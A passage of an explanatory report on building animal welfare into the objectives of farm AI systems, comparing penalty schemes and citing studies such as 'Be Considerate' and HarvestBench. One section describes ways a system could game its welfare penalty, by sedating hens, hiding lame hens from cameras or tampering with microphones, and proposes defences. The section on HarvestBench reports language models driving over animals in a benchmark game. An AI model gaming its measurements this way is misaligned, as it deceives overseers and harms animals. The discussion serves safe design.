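| Fence | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Yes | 2 |
| Compressor | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 6 | No | 3 |
| Bait | 12 | 0 | 36 | 12 | 4.8 | No | 4 |

Each rule leads to a different choice. With only the options penalty, the system puts out the bait. With the weighted sum, it runs the compressor. If welfare loss may not exceed 10 units, it builds the fence, which scores highest among the actions still allowed. Under strict priority, the system minimizes welfare loss and considers everything else only to break ties, so it does nothing.

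The weighted sum can produce any of these choices, depending on μ. The system puts out the bait if μ is below 0.125, runs the compressor if μ is between 0.125 and 0.4, builds the fence if μ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and does nothing if μ is higher. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a paper on training robots, points out that no systematic procedure exists for tuning such weights. A large enough reward can also outweigh any amount of suffering. If the compressor were worth 100 points, the system would run it even if it caused 20 times as much distress.

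A fixed limit rules this out, but it can also block things people want. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system that can't break eggs to make an omelette, however much anyone wants one, because it must never do anything irreversible. On the farm, a daily limit on distress might forbid catching hens to vaccinate them, even if the vaccine would spare them weeks of illness. A limit also gives the system no reason to do better than it requires. With a limit of 10 units, for example, the system could run the compressor for the full 50 hours allowed.

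*CineWild* (Pueyo, Caballero and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for wildlife-filming drones that combines a fixed limit with a graded penalty. The drone may never come within a set distance of an animal or enter its field of view at close range. Outside that forbidden zone, the drone still incurs a penalty for being close enough to disturb the animal with its noise, and the penalty rises steeply as it approaches, so it zooms in instead of flying closer. The designers set the distances for each species. Giraffes, for example, have reacted to drones flying lower than 60 meters and within 100 meters horizontally.

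Pueyo and colleagues tested the flight controller only in simulation, with shorter distances than those from field studies. The controller also uses distance as a proxy for noise, so it would treat a quieter drone the same as a louder one unless someone changed the settings. Another wildlife drone, in *ConservationBots* (2023), can't locate the animal exactly, so its planner must keep the probability that the animal is outside a set radius above a minimum. A farm system that can only estimate how hens feel could similarly be required to show that serious distress is unlikely.

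An advantage of strict priority is that nobody needs to know beforehand how much welfare is achievable. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that first maximize one reward, then maximize a second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on. To keep trivial differences from deciding the choice, the algorithms can treat actions within a small tolerance of the best as equally good.

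That tolerance is risky when a harm is mild but lasts a long time. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with tolerance τ, the total shortfall on the top priority can eventually reach τ/(1 − γ). Suppose τ is 0.2 units and γ is 0.99 per hour. Running the compressor for one more hour adds 0.2 units to the shortfall, which is within the tolerance, so the system may run it every hour, for a discounted total of 0.2/0.01 = 20 units. The algorithms' guarantees also apply only after learning is finished, so animals could suffer before then.

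### Rewarding a system for what others get

The closest published method to a welfare term is "Be Considerate". Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave an AI system an additional reward based on the returns other agents will get after it finishes. A return is the discounted total of an agent's rewards. The system's reward at its final step is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F

where r₁ is the system's own reward and F summarizes the others' returns. The weights α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much each counts. Since the system may not know what is good for others, it works with several possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). F can take three forms:

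| Variant | F |
|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ P(V) · V(s′) |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) with a nonzero probability |
| Harm only | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) |

Here s₀ is the state at the start and s′ is the state when the system finishes. Suppose a designer has three equally likely guesses about how much hens like light at night, and all three give a return of 10 at the start. A bright lamp would change the returns to 14, 9 and 4, and a dim one would change all three to 9. The expected return is 9 for both lamps. The worst-case return is 4 for the bright lamp and 9 for the dim one, and the harm-only variant gives 7.7 for the bright lamp and 9 for the dim one. The system would therefore choose the dim lamp under the worst-case and harm-only variants, but would have no reason to prefer either lamp under the expected-return variant.

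This method handles several harms that option-based penalties miss. The value functions describe what others will get if they behave as they usually do, not the best they could get, so a rat that is likely to eat poisoned bait has a lower return. If a hen's rewards depend on how she feels, the compressor lowers her return too. The first two variants also reward the system for helping, but the harm-only variant would give it no reason to treat a hen that was already lame.

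In the revised version of their paper, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) tested the method in a simulated kitchen that a second cook uses after the AI system. In one scenario, the second cook has a peanut allergy and the system doesn't. When the system considered only its own future ability to cook, it wiped the kitchen down but did not disinfect it, so the second cook couldn't work there. When it also considered the second cook, it disinfected the kitchen, which took two extra steps. This supports measuring effects on a hen from her own position, since she needs sleep and quiet and a farm system doesn't.

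The main version of the method counts only what happens after the system finishes, so it can miss temporary suffering. If the compressor runs for 100 hours and stops before the system finishes, the hens' later returns may be unaffected. The 2021 paper includes a variant that adds the others' rewards at every step while the system is working, which is much closer to adding up welfare over time. In one experiment with this variant, two agents needed the same key. With a caring coefficient below about 0.011, the system left with the key and the other agent scored −123. Above that value, the system gave up one point to return the key, and the other agent scored −33.

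Giving other agents more weight did not always help. At coefficients above 1, the system let the other agent use the key first, which moved eight points from the system to that agent without improving the total. In another test, a system with a very high coefficient for a garden's owner built an expensive fence around the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

The harm-only variant can also permit harm because, as Alamdari and colleagues note, a system might do damage and then "just enough good to counterbalance" it. A farm system could run the compressor and give the hens extra mealworms, provided their predicted total return didn't fall. One protection is to consider each animal separately and give more weight to the worst off, as *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests for people.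 This would stop the system from offsetting one hen's misery with another's comfort, but it could still offset a hen's misery with comfort for the same hen.

### What the system would need to know about a hen

In "Be Considerate", the system doesn't need to know how many other agents there are or what actions they can take, but it does need a set of possible value functions with roughly accurate probabilities. The 2021 version suggests getting them by observation, simulation or asking many people, and acknowledges that the problem is unsolved. The 2022 version warns that a wrong set could make the system cause harm, and notes that rewards for different agents may be on very different scales.

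These requirements are hard to meet for animals. *Optimality-based reward learning with applications to toxicology* (2024) describes a way to learn a mouse's reward function from how far its behavior departs from the best possible behavior. This can work in a laboratory task, where the experimenter often knows what the mouse should do. Nobody knows the best behavior for a hen beside a noisy compressor, and if she can't do anything about the noise, her behavior may not show whether she minds it.

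Another shortcut is to assume that others have the same rewards as the system. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, estimate another agent's value by imagining the system in its place. This may be reasonable for two similar robots. But a farm system rewarded for lowering the electricity bill would rate the cheap compressor as good for the hens, whatever its effect on them.

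The only animal in the 2022 paper is a deer that eats vegetables. The paper also describes a version based on options, here meaning skills or tasks others may want to carry out, and suggests that the system could give some options a negative weight. In the deer's case, the system might then build a fence around the garden. That may be a sensible way to protect vegetables, but it shows that the formula can give an animal's abilities negative weight as easily as positive weight.

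### Ways to lower the penalty without helping the animals

A system can reduce the combined penalty by sedating the hens. In the table, the compressor's noise adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 points per hen. If a sedative removed every sign of a hen's distress and kept her from leaving the perch, the welfare term would fall to zero and the options term would rise from zero to 2, so sedating her would still lower the penalty by 2 points. A designer could forbid drugs that a vet hasn't prescribed, or penalize the noise itself as well as the hens' response to it. The drone controller does something similar by basing its penalty on the drone's distance from the animal, so sedating a lion wouldn't lower the penalty.

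The system could also lower the measured welfare loss by moving distressed animals out of sight. Suppose 90 hens have a welfare loss of 1 unit each and ten lame hens have a loss of 5 each. The average is 1.4, but it falls to 1 if the system moves the lame hens to a shed without cameras. To prevent this, the designer could fix the list of animals at the start and assume that any missing hen is as badly off as the worst one on record until someone finds her.

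Tampering with sensors is harder to rule out, since the system might wrap a microphone in insulation or play recordings of contented hens. People should therefore control the sensors and records separately from the system, treat a silent microphone as a bad reading, and inspect the house on random days. If they inspect on 5% of days and always recognize tampering, they have about a 79% chance of catching tampering that lasts 30 days.

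The penalty would be too large if the system counted the same noise twice. The system might add the compressor's 20 units when it switches the machine on, based on a forecast, and then add them again as microphones record the noise. The compressor's score would fall from 6 to 2, and the system would put out the bait instead, which scores 4.8 and makes no noise. To avoid this, the designer could penalize the noise only once, as in the stepwise baseline that Krakovna and colleagues favor. The system would apply the forecast penalty when it starts the compressor and later adjust it only by the difference between forecast and measurement.

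A single harm can also show up in several indicators. If the system adds separate penalties for hormones, calls and inactivity, it may count the same harm three times. It should combine the indicators into one estimate of welfare before applying the weight. A broken leg should still count in both the options term and the welfare term, since being unable to walk and being in pain are separate harms. But if the system infers pain from the fact that the hen isn't walking, it counts the loss of movement twice.

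False alarms are most harmful under a fixed limit because each one could stop useful work. On a farm where 5% of calls were negative, 84% of the alarms from the call-recognition program that Lefèvre and colleagues trained on hoofed animals would be false. If the system stopped work only after three alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, the false share would fall to about 27%, but the system would catch only 80% of real cases instead of 93%. Errors from the same animal or barn are unlikely to be independent, so the improvement would probably be smaller. A better response to a first alarm may be to switch the compressor off briefly and see whether the calls change.

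The weight given to each species can reverse a decision. The table gives an hour of severe pain the same weight for a rat as for a hen. If a rat's pain counted for a quarter as much, the bait's welfare loss would fall from 36 units to 9, and the system would put out the bait under both the weighted sum and the limit of 10. The designer could try a range of weights and have the system consult a person whenever different weights lead to different decisions. Setting a separate limit for each species removes the need for these weights, but somebody must still choose each limit.

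### What the options term still adds

Even with a good welfare measure, the options term matters because it penalizes painless killing. If the welfare term counts only suffering, killing a hen removes all the discomfort in the rest of her life. If that discomfort is 5 units, then at the weights in the table, killing her would subtract 1 point from the penalty through the welfare term but add 2 through the options term, so the system would need some other reason to do it. If she faced 50 units of untreatable pain, the welfare term would subtract 10 points and the system would put her down, as a good vet probably would.

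This protection depends on the weights. The system would favor killing a healthy hen with 15 units of minor discomfort ahead of her, because her death would lower the total penalty by 3 points. Under strict priority for welfare, the options term wouldn't protect her, because the system would consider it only to break ties. Counting pleasant hours as well as unpleasant ones would address the cause of the problem.

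The options term also covers harms before anyone can measure their effects. If the system fences off the yard overnight, the hens' hormones and calls won't change until at least the next morning, but the loss of options is immediate. For the many wild species that have no usable welfare indicator, the designer may have only a rough model of where an animal can go.

### Telling a language model to behave morally

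A company might skip the formula and put a language model in charge of the farm with instructions to behave well. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested something like this with a game in which a model drives two tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it using no extra fuel, go around it, which usually takes 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture altogether, which takes considerably more. The standard instructions tell the model that its team will be scored on deliveries, teamwork and morality, but they don't define morality or mention animals.

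The nine models drove over the animals in between 0.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 98.8% (GPT-4o mini) of encounters. They almost never hit rocks, which damage the tractor, so they could evidently use the controls. The model that killed the fewest animals also harvested the most of its own corn, so sparing animals didn't require a poor harvest.

In tests by Brazilek and colleagues, the moral instruction greatly reduced the share of animals driven over by models that reason before answering. Six of these models drove over 0.4% to 38.7% of the animals they met with the instruction, compared with 84.6% to 100% without it. Two models that don't reason killed most of the animals either way. With the instruction in place, turning off reasoning in Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its rate from 4.5% to 94.3%.

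The effect was also fragile. The standard instructions contained four points about how to drive, none of which mentioned animals. With these points, Claude Sonnet 5 killed 18% of the animals it met and Gemini 2.5 Flash killed 39%. Without them, the rates were about 3% and 4%. Filler text of the same length had no such effect on Gemini, and neither did any one of the four points alone. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the driving instructions led the models to think like machine operators, but their tests don't establish the cause. A real farm system's instructions would consist mostly of operating instructions like these.

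Telling the models that treatment of animals would count toward their score worked much better, reducing the rate from 19.0% to 0.6% in Sonnet 5 and from 7.5% to 0.4% in Haiku 4.5. This favors an explicit welfare term over a general appeal to morality, but the evidence comes from only two models, and they may behave differently when nobody is scoring their treatment of animals.

The models also behaved as if they had their own weights. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when avoiding them took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and boars more often than pigs. The models may have treated farm animals as valuable property or wild ones as pests. A designer using the combined formula would at least have to write such a preference down, where other people could object to it.

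HarvestBench tests whether models kill animals, which a penalty based on the animals' own options could also discourage if it counted effects far enough into the future. No animal in the game suffers while keeping its options, so a low kill rate doesn't show that a model would turn down a loud compressor. The game also stops and names the animal before each decision. It doesn't stop when the tractors take corn from a neighbor's field, and the moral instruction made no significant difference in that case.

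A compressor's hum would probably go unmentioned too. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* describes a companion test in which models book outings for travelers without being told that some of the outings harm animals. Four models took both tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the booking test and worst on the farm test. A test for the compressor could similarly ask a model to choose a cooling system from a catalog that lists price, power use and noise level but has no information about hens.
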